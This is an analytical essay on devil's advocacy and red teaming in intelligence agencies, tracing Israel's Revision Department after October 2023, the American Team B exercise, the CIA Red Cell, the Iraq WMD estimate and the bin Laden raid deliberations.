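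More detailed warnings also failed. V. had described the forces, the targets and the method. Hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that dozens of Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards. Halevi and other commanders discussed this and concluded that it was probably an exercise, because Hamas had done the same in earlier ones. Some leaders have since said that nobody warned them of an imminent planned invasion, but Harding considers expecting such a warning an impossibly high standard for any intelligence service.

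Decision-makers most likely failed to act on the department's warnings because they already held the belief it was challenging. Roll compares this with 1973, when one senior figure argued for a different view for months, and finds nobody comparable in 2023. Kuperwasser published a paper in June 2023 calling for the demilitarisation of Gaza. When he presented its argument to decision-makers, they told him that every professional was convinced that Israel had deterred Hamas. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger department would have persuaded such people.

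Politicians had their own reasons to hold on to the belief. Stein (2024), in *Bringing Politics Back In*, argues that civilian leaders' worldviews and priorities explain whether and when they challenge intelligence estimates. Roll writes that the Israeli government had built its Palestinian policy on the idea that Hamas would keep Gaza fairly quiet, and that Hamas's rule there gave it an argument against negotiating over a Palestinian state. Accepting the department's warning would have meant reconsidering that policy. Kuperwasser points out that AMAN still told politicians things they did not want to hear. In several letters to the government in 2023, it warned that Iran and Hezbollah saw Israel's internal conflict as weakness. The letters did not name Gaza as a possible source of attack.

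A shared belief would also explain why the army's temporary red teams reached the wrong conclusion in September. The army set them up in the weeks before the attack to re-examine its core assumptions about Hamas, possibly as part of the same effort as Finkelman's request. At the end of September, according to Ynet, they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, was pragmatic and did not want an escalation. They were due to submit further conclusions in November.

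This result counts against Hanauer and Connell's argument that structured analytic techniques would have helped AMAN's analysts resist the conventional view. How much the techniques help depends largely on how people use them. Kuperwasser writes that no red team at AMAN reasoned as Hamas would. Its analysts sometimes used analysis of competing hypotheses, but they had ruled out a broad above-ground attack from Gaza, and the method cannot favour a hypothesis that analysts leave out.

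The army's evidence for a shared belief calls for some caution because it spreads the blame. Intelligence sources used the inquiry to argue that the main failure belonged to Israel as a whole, including its politicians. In November 2025, a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's investigations and rejected five, including the one on the conception, Israel Hayom reported. But Roll, Kuperwasser, and Hanauer and Connell also describe a belief that reached from analysts to the prime minister. According to JNS, the panel concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of information and that the intelligence could and should have led to an alert.

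### Reforms up to late 2026

Haliva resigned, and Major General Shlomi Binder replaced him in August 2024. The February 2025 inquiry criticised groupthink in AMAN and recommended strengthening the Revision Department, but did not treat this as a major solution. It put more emphasis on hiring people with broader academic training, keeping specialists in their posts for longer and making one person responsible for warning of a general war.

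Binder approved the appointment of Moshe Schneid, a reserve brigadier general, to expand the department. The Jerusalem Post expected it to grow to the size of a brigade and to check essentially all the work of the Research Division and Unit 8200. The Hebrew word for a brigade is also used for a division of AMAN, so "brigade" probably refers to the department's organisational rank, not to thousands of staff.

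A larger department could search Unit 8200's reports for evidence like V.'s, which one civilian and a few reservists could hardly do. It is less certain that anyone would take its conclusions more seriously. If it objects to far more assessments than before, analysts may see its criticism as even more routine.

By July 2026, the reforms AMAN was publicising mostly concerned intelligence for troops in the field. *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* (Ben Kimon, 2026) describes forward intelligence centres among the fighting units, twice as many intelligence officers in each battalion and a shorter delay between finding a target and firing at it. These changes help soldiers who are already fighting. They could also produce more reports from the border, but AMAN had plenty of those in 2023 and did not believe them.

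AMAN's officials accept that technology and field units are not enough. Israel National News' *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence* (2026) reports that they want senior officers to listen to people who challenge assumptions, including junior soldiers. Neither article names a procedure for this or mentions the Revision Department, so it is unclear how far Schneid's expansion has gone. Ofer Shelah (2025) argues in a Hebrew essay that structural reform alone cannot guarantee improvement, because the deeper problem is how intelligence officers talk to one another and to politicians.

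The army's first investigations left out its handling of Jericho Wall since 2018. In November 2025 the chief of staff appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to examine it, and Israel National News reported in July 2026 that his inquiry was still under way. Numa said he was shocked that people in some units believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. His panel can investigate only military officials, although the department's head wrote that his September notes had also gone to political leaders.

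## The American attempt at a devil's advocate, 1973 to 1975, and the Team B exercise

American analysts also failed to foresee the October 1973 war. On the day it began, the CIA's daily bulletin said that neither side seemed bent on starting a war. Israel responded to its own failure by creating a permanent devil's advocate office. American officials discussed the idea for sixteen months and then let it drop. The decade's best-known challenge to American intelligence analysts came instead from a board of outsiders who already believed the analysts were wrong.

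### Colby's automatic challenge

William Colby had been director of the CIA for about a month when the Arab-Israeli war broke out in October 1973. On 27 October he wrote to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the intelligence agencies' main problem had been interpretation, not a lack of facts. He wanted to build into their work "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". His staff predicted that everyone would want such a mechanism but would disagree about the details.

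In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts from across the government. He thought the method should be tried more, especially on estimates that the agencies passed unanimously year after year. For those, he suggested printing the advocate's dissent in an annex and labelling it artificial. By November, officials had used a devil's advocate three times, once on a paper about Soviet policy.

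That month the Product Review Division, a unit of Colby's staff, finished a proposal. The division had mostly interviewed current and former managers of the offices that an advocate would criticise, because the idea could not work without them. The managers had many objections. They thought analysts should argue out their differences among themselves, early in the drafting. They said that papers for the White House often had deadlines too tight for a formal challenge, and that an advocate whom everyone knows to be playing a part tends to take increasingly extreme positions. One officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with the advocate's view, other than worry about it, if the agencies had no reason to think it correct.

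George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, also feared that an advocate would confuse policymakers. He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, though it would be rash to assume they always are. But a devil's advocate can be worth having even if the majority is usually right, as the former heads of Israel's Revision Department argue. Carver did agree that near-unanimous papers on vital interests needed particular care.

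The proposal's options ranged from a single temporary challenger to a new office as large as Carver's. The division found that the options "least likely to have a real impact" were generally "the ones most acceptable to the producing managers". Richard Shryock, who headed the division, thought the challenge should be aimed at analysts, not policymakers, and should alert analysts to things they had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed. This would have answered the objection about confusing policymakers, but not the one about deadlines.

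General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise in February 1975. The officers in charge of estimates would make sure that minority views got a hearing. Carver would also appoint a devil's advocate, a senior and experienced officer, but normally only if a paper met one of three conditions:

- it was unusually significant for American interests and policies
- its judgments were clearly controversial
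- its estimates, if wrong, would probably have very harmful effects on American policy

The condition about harm would have covered an estimate that war was unlikely in October 1973, but the condition about controversy would not have, because so few analysts disagreed. The choice would have been Carver's, and he had just advised against a formal devil's advocate. There is no record that Colby made a decision on Wilson's compromise. The CIA did not create its Red Cell, a small unit for unconventional analysis, until after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

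### Who asked for Team B

The Team A/Team B exercise of 1976 came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of business executives, scientists, retired officers and other public figures, and not from Colby's initiative, although Graham took part in both. The board believed that the CIA's annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces understated the threat. In August 1975 the board's chairman asked President Ford for a competitive analysis. Colby persuaded the board to look at that year's estimate first. The board found weaknesses in it and asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

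The board had good reason to be suspicious. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in a CIA book about the agency's record, describes how badly analysts had underestimated the Soviet build-up. In 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. They had assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack. Pipes (1986) recalls in *Team B* that the CIA had also just raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8 per cent of national output to 11–13 per cent.

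The three B teams studied Soviet air defences, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives, meaning what the leaders wanted their forces for. Team A consisted of the analysts already writing the 1976 estimate. The CIA easily found technical experts for the teams on air defence and accuracy. Bush chose Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, to lead the team on objectives.

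Pipes took two members from a list the CIA gave him and proposed the others himself. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), he hoped at an early meeting to recruit Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence who had already published warnings about the nuclear balance that year. Nitze joined. In the introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the members acknowledged that the organisers had "deliberately selected" people with a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies' consensus. Their task was to find out whether they could make a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates suggested, and nobody asked for a case that those aims were less ambitious.

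Pipes asked CIA officials whether his team should act as judges or as advocates. They told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate. The team members therefore sincerely believed their conclusions, as in a shadow paper, but had been asked for a one-sided case, as in an *ipcha mistabra* paper. The Revision Department tries to keep the two separate.

### Two quiet teams and one that leaked

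The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) compares how the three teams worked. On the technical questions, the B teams and the CIA's analysts had a real exchange, and the committee thought the B teams contributed constructively. There was little exchange on Soviet objectives, where the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents. The committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the result.

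The technical teams probably attracted little attention because their questions, unlike the one about Soviet objectives, had no obvious political answer. The question of Soviet objectives bore directly on détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union, and on the SALT negotiations to limit nuclear weapons, because both looked naive if Soviet leaders were seeking superiority. According to Garthoff's CIA chapter, at about the time the board was pressing for the exercise, some of its members were helping to organise the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against détente and SALT.

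Bush and the board's chairman had ordered secrecy, but details of the Pipes team's work reached the press, most prominently The New York Times on 26 December 1976. The Senate committee could not establish who leaked them. Opponents of détente could now cite a secret official study, or a garbled version of it. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who defended the team, said in 1978 that its views had gone from heresy to respectability in about a year.

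The exercise had less effect on the estimates themselves. The committee rejected a press claim that the team had reversed the 1976 estimate. Garthoff found that some CIA statements about Soviet aims became more cautious, and that the exercise encouraged the military intelligence services, which already held similar views. The team's effect on public opinion is harder to judge, because the Soviet build-up was real and would have alarmed many Americans anyway.

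### What the team claimed and what was true

Garthoff compares the team's claims with what the United States later learned:

| Subject | The Pipes team in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile | The programme would continue apace | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | Could be converted to intercontinental range | The Soviet Union converted none |
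| Mobile defence against missiles | The Soviet Union would field one | It did not |
| Military spending | The civilian economy was unlikely to limit strategic forces | Leaders had just cut the rate of spending and did not raise it for nine years |
| Military superiority | Soviet leaders might expect enough of it within ten years to challenge the West directly | 6,000 strategic warheads to America's 9,200 in 1980, and 10,700 to 12,700 in 1990 |

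Every error in the table exaggerates the threat. If poor information had been the only cause, some of the errors should have understated it.

Garthoff had argued against such views in the 1970s, so he was not a neutral judge. But Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reached much the same conclusion from Soviet documents, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. Around 1970 Soviet planners decided to increase the number of warheads on intercontinental missiles to between 6,200 and 6,500 by the early 1980s, and then stop there. American intelligence saw constant growth and predicted in 1981–82 that the number would reach about 10,000 by 1988. Podvig found nothing in the documents to suggest that the Soviet Union was aiming for a first strike. He attributes the build-up mostly to the momentum of its military industry,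 though he does not call it benign.

Some of the evidence about Soviet aims fitted both views. The Soviet Union was building command posts and missile silos that could withstand a nuclear attack. The Pipes team considered the hardened command posts clear evidence that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war. Podvig considers the hardened silos evidence that it wanted to be able to strike back after an attack. A country with either aim would want such protection.

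Guided warheads are more useful evidence. They would have made Soviet missiles much more accurate, and so better at destroying American missiles in their silos. The Soviet Union was developing them in the late 1970s but did not put them on the missiles it deployed then. Podvig thinks a country planning a first strike would have been very unlikely to give them up. The Pipes team could not have known in 1976 that the Soviet Union would deploy its missiles without them.

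### Missing evidence as a sign of concealment

The team's reasoning was weakest on submarines. American missile submarines were safe as long as the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways of detecting them other than by sound. In 1975 American analysts thought these methods were unlikely to work within ten years.

Team B wrote that, after such an effort, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one without American intelligence noticing. The simpler explanation was that the research had not worked. Garthoff reports that the threat never arose.

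Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with the argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a secret system exists. If it exists, there is a 60 per cent chance that they will find no trace of it, and if it doesn't, they will certainly find none. Before they look, the chance that the system exists and they miss it is 20 per cent of 60 per cent, or 12 per cent, and the chance that there is no system is 80 per cent. If they then find nothing, the probability that the system exists falls to 12 out of 92, or about 13 per cent. If the Soviet Union could hide the system perfectly, the probability would stay at 20 per cent. Finding nothing doesn't make the system more likely in either case.

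The team was right to question the analysts' confidence. It wrote that the chance of a Soviet success was not zero, and that nobody could estimate it properly without a thorough review of the evidence. That was a good reason to do the review, but not to suspect that a system was already at sea.

The team treated Soviet caution in a similar way. It argued that Soviet leaders were careful because they judged the balance of power realistically, and that they would become bolder as the balance shifted in their favour. This could have been true, since a rival's restraint can be part of a deception, as Hamas's was before October 2023. But if both caution and aggression count as signs of hostile intentions, nothing the rival does can count against the theory.

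### The case for the team

The team's defenders argue that its members were reasonably chosen for its purpose. Moynihan pointed out that the exercise was meant to discover why earlier estimates had been so misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. He compared this with a hypothetical 1962 team of people who had doubted the "missile gap", an earlier belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the Senate committee had criticised the team's procedures without judging whether its conclusions were right.

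Pipes defended the team's main criticism, that the CIA was mirror-imaging. He argued that analysts cannot interpret a weapon without some idea of its owner's purpose, just as a knife means one thing in a chef's hands and another in a gang leader's. American analysts regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide and assumed that Soviet leaders did too, but Soviet military writers discussed how to win one. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the team's report, maintains that some of the faults the team identified still affect American assessments of adversaries.

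CIA officials partly agreed with the team's criticism. In *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an internal assessment from February 1977, they called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but thought the team was "close to the mark" in complaining that analysts made too little effort to understand Soviet motives. The Senate committee also found the 1976 estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives too brief to be useful.

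The defenders are right that analysts in the 1960s underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, partly because they misjudged what its leaders wanted, and that mirror-imaging is a serious error. But a rival who thinks differently is not necessarily more aggressive. Soviet military writing was weak evidence that the Soviet Union was, because officers in any country are likely to write about winning wars. Pipes begins his article with the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saying that anyone in his post who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war deserved to be impeached, which did not mean that the United States intended to start one.

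Moynihan's argument justifies including critics of the CIA's view of the Soviet Union, but not leaving out everyone who thought that view too sombre. Garthoff writes that the CIA needed a more imaginative "Team C" instead. Within ten years the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was calling for radical disarmament, a possibility that a team chosen for its sombre views was unlikely to explore. The Senate committee wanted outside reviews to continue, but with a broad range of opinion on the panels.

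### Missile accuracy and Soviet intentions

The B team challenged American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy, a question of fact that did not depend on anyone's view of the Soviet Union. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land, so a smaller radius means a more accurate missile. Before 1976, American analysts put this radius at about 470 metres for the new Soviet missiles. After the challenge, they generally assumed about 400 metres, which was further from the real figure of 650 to 700 metres given by Podvig.

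A small change in accuracy greatly changes the danger to a missile silo. Suppose, as an invented example, that a warhead destroys any silo within 400 metres of where it lands. If half the warheads land within 400 metres of their targets, half will succeed. If the radius containing half of them is 470 metres, about 39 per cent will succeed, on the usual assumption about how shots scatter, and if it is 700 metres, only about 20 per cent will. The revised estimate would therefore make each warhead look about two and a half times as dangerous as it was.

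The quiet, courteous exchange on accuracy thus did not produce a better answer, but it left a claim that later evidence could correct. American analysts first estimated a radius of about 220 metres for an improved version of one Soviet missile. In 1985 they raised this to about 390 metres, which was within the range that Podvig found in the Soviet documents.

No comparable correction was possible for Soviet intentions. When the agencies wrote a separate estimate of Soviet objectives in January 1977, they set out two general lines of argument without trying to choose between them. According to the covering note, which the State Department has since published, there was very little hard evidence about Soviet objectives for strategic forces. Presenting both arguments was more honest than forcing a consensus, but it left policymakers free to pick the one they already preferred.

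The Pipes team differed from the technical teams in both its subject and how its members were chosen, so the exercise cannot show how much each difference contributed to the team's failure. Each probably made the effect of the other worse. A like-minded team can badly misjudge a missile's accuracy, but test data may eventually correct the error. When such a team studies a rival's intentions, it can fit almost any evidence to what its members already believe.

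Bush could have reduced this problem by asking both sides to write down what they expected to see if they were right. The Pipes team did make some such predictions, including that the SS-16 programme would continue and that Backfire production would reach about 500 aircraft by early 1984. If the team had agreed in advance that much lower numbers would count against its view of Soviet aims, officials could have begun checking that view within a few years, long before the Soviet archives opened.

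## American red teams after 11 September 2001 and the Iraq weapons failure

Colby's proposal had gone unused for twenty-six years when another CIA director, George Tenet, created a permanent unit to challenge the agency's analysts. Around midnight on 12 September 2001, the day after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, Tenet called in Jami Miscik, a senior official on the analytical side. She and two senior analysts formed the unit, called the Red Cell, the next morning. Tenet's instruction was "Tell me things others don't", and he wanted senior officials to feel uncomfortable. Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, describes the unit's beginnings in a passage reprinted on the blog Isegoria.

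The CIA had done little work of this kind on terrorism. Its inspector general later found that one group of analysts in the Counterterrorism Center had produced a single piece of alternative analysis before the attacks. The analysts said they had not had time to do more.

### The Red Cell's brief and readers

Each Red Cell memo carried a notice that the unit's papers were "intended to provoke thought rather than to provide authoritative assessment". Readers therefore knew they were getting speculation and not the CIA's considered view.

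Miscik deliberately left terrorism experts out of the first team and included only one Middle East specialist. The other members were junior and senior CIA analysts, a mid-level federal employee, an analyst from the National Security Agency and a CIA case officer. Richard Shryock had recommended challengers like these in 1974, people who did not share the experts' preconceptions or read all the current intelligence. Carmen Medina, a senior CIA analyst, thought the early team was still too uniform. She said it was mostly white and male, and so lacked some perspectives from the developing world.

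The team wrote three-page memos with titles such as "The View from Usama's Cave", in which they imagined what Osama bin Laden might be thinking. Some senior analysts resented having non-experts question their work. Paul Frandano, who co-directed the unit for its first four years, thought that annoying them was part of the job. Philip Mudd, then deputy director for analysis at the Counterterrorist Center, did not object to the memos but always asked what he was supposed to do with them. An officer had raised the same problem with Colby's devil's advocate. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, thought policymakers liked speculative papers because they distrusted anyone who told them there was only one possible outcome.

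The unit soon took on more subjects. Clement writes in *The Early Years of Intel Integration* that it went on to cover most regions and topics, and that analysts from other agencies sometimes joined it for a time.

Two memos that WikiLeaks published in 2010 illustrate this later work. In one, the unit considered the consequences if other countries came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". The Los Angeles Times' *‘Secret’ CIA memo on WikiLeaks is not very revelatory* (2010) compared it to the musings of a think tank. The unit wrote the other, the CIA's *Afghanistan* (2010), after the Dutch government fell over its commitment of troops to the war. The unit warned that the United States could not count on European apathy, and suggested that Afghan women could help win over European audiences, as DW's *Marketing war* (2010) reported. This was advice on how to defend a policy,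 and a unit can think unconventionally about that without challenging anything its readers believe.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons

Thirteen months after Tenet created the Red Cell, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD). They judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and could have a bomb by the end of the decade. They also judged that it had biological weapons and mobile laboratories for making them, was producing chemical weapons again, and probably had a stockpile of up to 500 tonnes.

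The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found that all of this was wrong. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been right about little except the range of Iraq's missiles.

The analysts had good reasons to be suspicious of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that it had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than almost anyone had expected. Iraq had hidden that programme, and it went on to obstruct United Nations inspectors. Tenet (2004), in *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, defended the estimate partly by citing this history.

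In 1999 US intelligence agencies were still open about how much they were assuming. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* quotes them telling Congress that year that they had no direct evidence that Iraq had used the time since the American and British air strikes of December 1998 to rebuild its weapons programmes, but that its past behaviour made this likely. The WMD Commission found that by 2002 this reasonable hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption", and that analysts wanted proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

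For example, when Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies believed it wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Team B had reasoned in much the same way in 1976, when it treated a lack of evidence about Soviet submarine detection as a possible sign of secrecy.

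The commission blamed the analysts for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had, not for suspecting Iraq or failing to discover what only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew. Business Insider quotes a RAND Corporation finding that officials dropped several qualifiers as the draft moved up the chain of command.

The commission found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgments. The National Interest's *What Israel Can Learn from U.S. Intelligence Failures* blames the Bush administration for politicising the conclusions to justify an invasion. Both can be true, because politicians can exaggerate an estimate without influencing the people who wrote it.

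### What a key assumptions check would have exposed

The official inquiries identified several premises behind the estimate. The table shows each one's rating on the three-point scale for a key assumptions check, based on information that the agencies had or could have obtained in 2002.

| Premise | What analysts could have found | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq still has weapons, because it hid them before | A real history of concealment, but little recent evidence | Supported with caveats |
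| Evidence against the weapons is a sign of concealment | No possible finding would count against the theory | Unsupported |
| The tubes are for centrifuges | They matched the tubes in Iraq's declared rockets | Unsupported |
| The main source on mobile laboratories is reliable | The Defense Department had not properly vetted him | Unsupported |
| Many reports amount to strong confirmation | Some of them came from the same source | Unsupported |

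The main source on the laboratories was an informant with the code name Curveball, who had invented his story. CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because he told them what they already believed. A check would have shown that almost all the agencies' information about the laboratories came from him, though it could not have proved that he was lying. A second check a few months later could have found more, because serious doubts about Curveball emerged inside the agencies after the estimate. Nobody passed those doubts on to Secretary of State Colin Powell before he presented the American case to the United Nations.

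The problem of relying on one source was easy to underestimate because officials saw a steady flow of reports on the same topic. If analysts start with even odds that the laboratories exist, and a report of them is three times as likely when they exist as when they don't, one report raises the probability to 75 per cent. Four independent reports would raise it to about 99 per cent, because each multiplies the odds by three, giving 81 to 1. Four reports that all repeat Curveball should leave it at 75 per cent, and it should return to 50 per cent once analysts learn that he made everything up.

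However, a check would not have led the agencies to the truth, because the false premise that Iraq still had weapons was the best supported of the five. Careful analysts would probably still have believed that Iraq had some chemical or biological weapons, while admitting that they were inferring this from its past. They would have had much less reason to say that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, a claim for which most agencies had called the tubes "compelling evidence".

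Hindsight also makes the ratings look easier than they would have been. The same analysts who believed the tubes were for centrifuges would have done the check, and they could have rated that premise "supported". Some agencies already disagreed about the tubes but had not persuaded the majority. A different result would probably have required someone outside the majority to do the rating.

It is hard to say whether a more honest estimate would have prevented the war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force with correct information. But a careful estimate in 2002 would have given Congress more reason for doubt without giving it the correct answer.

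### Why the Red Cell did not test the estimate

In its July 2004 report, the Senate committee blamed a "collective presumption" that Iraq had an active and growing weapons programme, according to a summary by OnTheIssues (2004). The committee concluded that the agencies did not use their formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions because this presumption was so strong.

In *How Saddam Might Draw Out a WMD-less Fight*, dated 9 October 2002, the CIA's Red Cell imagined how Saddam might resist an invasion without using weapons of mass destruction. He could retreat into the cities, as Chechen fighters had done against the Russians in Grozny, or flood the approaches to Baghdad. The idea was original, but the unit did not consider that he might fight this way because he had no such weapons.

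Later papers by the CIA's Red Cell repeated the omission. In January, *Saddam's Eleventh Hour Options* (2003) suggested that Saddam might pretend to discover some hidden weapons material, execute a few culprits and hand over a token amount, but did not suggest that he might have nothing to hand over. A report of 7 February 2003 described how he could use his mobile biological laboratories while on the run, a scenario built on Curveball's story. In March, in *If Saddam Should Accept Exile* (2003), the Red Cell worried about who would control his "secret WMD stocks" if he left.

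The questions officials asked the unit partly explain this. In February they asked what would happen if Saddam disappeared, and in a memo of 10 March the CIA's Red Cell speculated, on request, about his last-minute tactics. The UK Ministry of Defence would call this the work of a red cell, not a red team. The unit had issued about a hundred numbered reports by early 2003, so it may have questioned the weapons in another paper. But its brief did not require it to review estimates, and a group can imagine many surprising moves by a rival while accepting the prevailing view of his weapons.

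### The 2004 act and Directive 203

The CIA promised changes as soon as the Senate committee published its report. According to the Toledo Blade (2004), John McLaughlin, soon to be the agency's acting director, said that a devil's advocate would review all future national estimates. This went much further than the 1975 compromise, which would have used one only for selected papers.

Congress then passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies. The Act made the director responsible for encouraging sound analytic methods and for alternative analysis ("commonly referred to as 'red team analysis'") of the information and conclusions in intelligence products.

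The WMD Commission reported the following March. In its covering letter, it wrote that one of the main causes of the failure was that analysts had not made clear how much they were assuming. It also recommended a formal system of competitive and contrarian analysis by groups "licensed to be troublesome". The commissioners had learned from Team B, and wanted these groups to argue in both directions instead of always taking a harder line.

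In 2007 the director's office implemented the law through Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for analysts. One standard called for alternative analysis "where appropriate" and for insights from structured techniques "to the extent possible". According to The National Interest, the 2015 version has five general standards and nine for analytic tradecraft, which still include alternative analysis.

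The qualifying words leave much of the decision to the people whose work needs checking. Analysts and managers who are sure of a judgment are the least likely to think an alternative is appropriate, and they can meet the standard with a weak one that no reader will take seriously. But under a stricter rule, a devil's advocate on every paper would soon become routine.

There is little public evidence of how far analysts comply. For several years after the reforms, most still relied on unstructured judgment, and many argued that structured techniques could not handle the number of variables in a real intelligence problem. Several agencies have since set up small groups of specialists who help analysts use the techniques. Researchers have run experiments to test whether the techniques improve judgments.

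The Defense Intelligence Agency also created a devil's advocate post after the 2001 attacks. In 2011, however, the agencies abolished their formal structure for strategic warning, which officials in the 1970s had called insurance against another Pearl Harbor. Clement describes the Red Cell as still active, but it is unclear how much the agencies were still using it or the directive by late 2026. In 2023, the special counsel John Durham recommended that the Justice Department consider appointing someone to challenge politically sensitive FBI surveillance applications.

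### The search for Osama bin Laden

In early 2011, CIA analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Much of the evidence also fit other occupants, such as another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or a rich recluse. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that officials discussed the question in roughly 40 intelligence reviews.

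Several groups independently examined the case and estimated the probability that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a teaching guide to Zenko's book, counts the Red Cell's alternative analyses before the raid as a success. These groups had a more useful task than the Red Cell had in the Iraq papers, because they had to ask whether the main judgment was true.

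The estimates varied widely. At a meeting with President Obama in March, the head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance at 95 per cent. Most people seemed to put it at about 80, the senior CIA official Michael Morell said 60, and some said 40 or 30. The blog emptywheel (2011) quotes Bob Woodward's report that Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, gave about 40 per cent at one White House meeting.

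Morell told Obama that everyone had the same information and that their differences came from experience. Analysts who had spent five years successfully hunting al-Qaeda were confident, while people who remembered the Iraq estimate were not. Wei's *Real life probability quiz* quotes Morell as saying he would not go above 60 per cent even if a human source had told the CIA directly that bin Laden was there.

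That remark casts doubt on his figure, because if Morell put the probability at 60 per cent without such a source, a report from one should have moved him higher unless he thought it worthless. Curveball had given him a reason to distrust sources, but a good source's report is still evidence. In an interview carried by WUSF (2014), Jeffrey Friedman said that Morell had told Obama he was deliberately giving a low number because of Iraq. Obama would have learned more if Morell had given his real estimate and warned him separately about the quality of the evidence.

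Obama complained that his advisers were giving him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and said the odds were about fifty-fifty. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that he could have combined the figures instead. If a president hears 40 per cent and 80 per cent and has no reason to trust one more than the other, he should act as if the chance were 60 per cent. To get 50 per cent, he would have to give the lower figure three times as much weight as the higher one. The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, doubts that Obama meant fifty-fifty as an estimate. Kay thinks Obama was recognising that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there.

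A single probability would not have told the president how quickly it might change, so Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend that analysts also report how far new information could shift their estimate. If another month of surveillance would probably settle the question, waiting might be worth the risk that bin Laden would move, but if analysts expected to learn nothing more, their disagreement was no reason to delay.

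Obama ordered the raid, and American forces killed bin Laden in the compound on 1 May 2011, Washington time. The review seems to have lowered confidence without changing the decision. If Obama did think the odds were even, he acted on a lower probability than most of his advisers had given him.

The stakes determine whether such a review can change a decision. Suppose killing bin Laden gains 100 points and raiding the wrong house loses 60. The raid is worthwhile if the chance that he is there is above 37.5 per cent, so estimates of 40, 50, 80 and 95 per cent all lead to the same choice. If raiding the wrong house loses 150 points, the chance must be above 60 per cent, and a review that lowered the president's estimate from 80 to 50 per cent would stop the raid. *The Decision in Favor of Operation Neptune Spear* describes widespread doubts that nearly ended the plan, so the sceptics may have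 come close to stopping it.

The doubts may also have affected how Obama acted. Gorman and Entous (2011), in *U.S. Rolled Dice in bin Laden Raid*, report that he chose to send troops into the house, although bombing it would have put fewer Americans at risk. Troops could find out whether bin Laden was there, which mattered more because Obama's advisers were so unsure.

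## Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Researchers have tested devil's advocates by giving small groups invented problems, assigning a challenger to only some of the groups, and comparing the results. No such comparison is possible for a real case like the 2002 estimate on Iraq, which can't be rerun with a devil's advocate. Management researchers have mostly asked whether an assigned challenger improves a group's plans, and have usually found that it does. Social psychologists have compared assigned challengers with sincere dissenters, and have found that people think less hard in response to the assigned ones.

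### Plans with and without a challenger

The management experiments compare three ways of running a planning meeting. In a consensus meeting, members talk until everyone can accept a plan. In devil's advocacy, some members criticise a plan that others have written. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also write a full counter-plan based on opposite assumptions. This method is a small version of competitive analysis.

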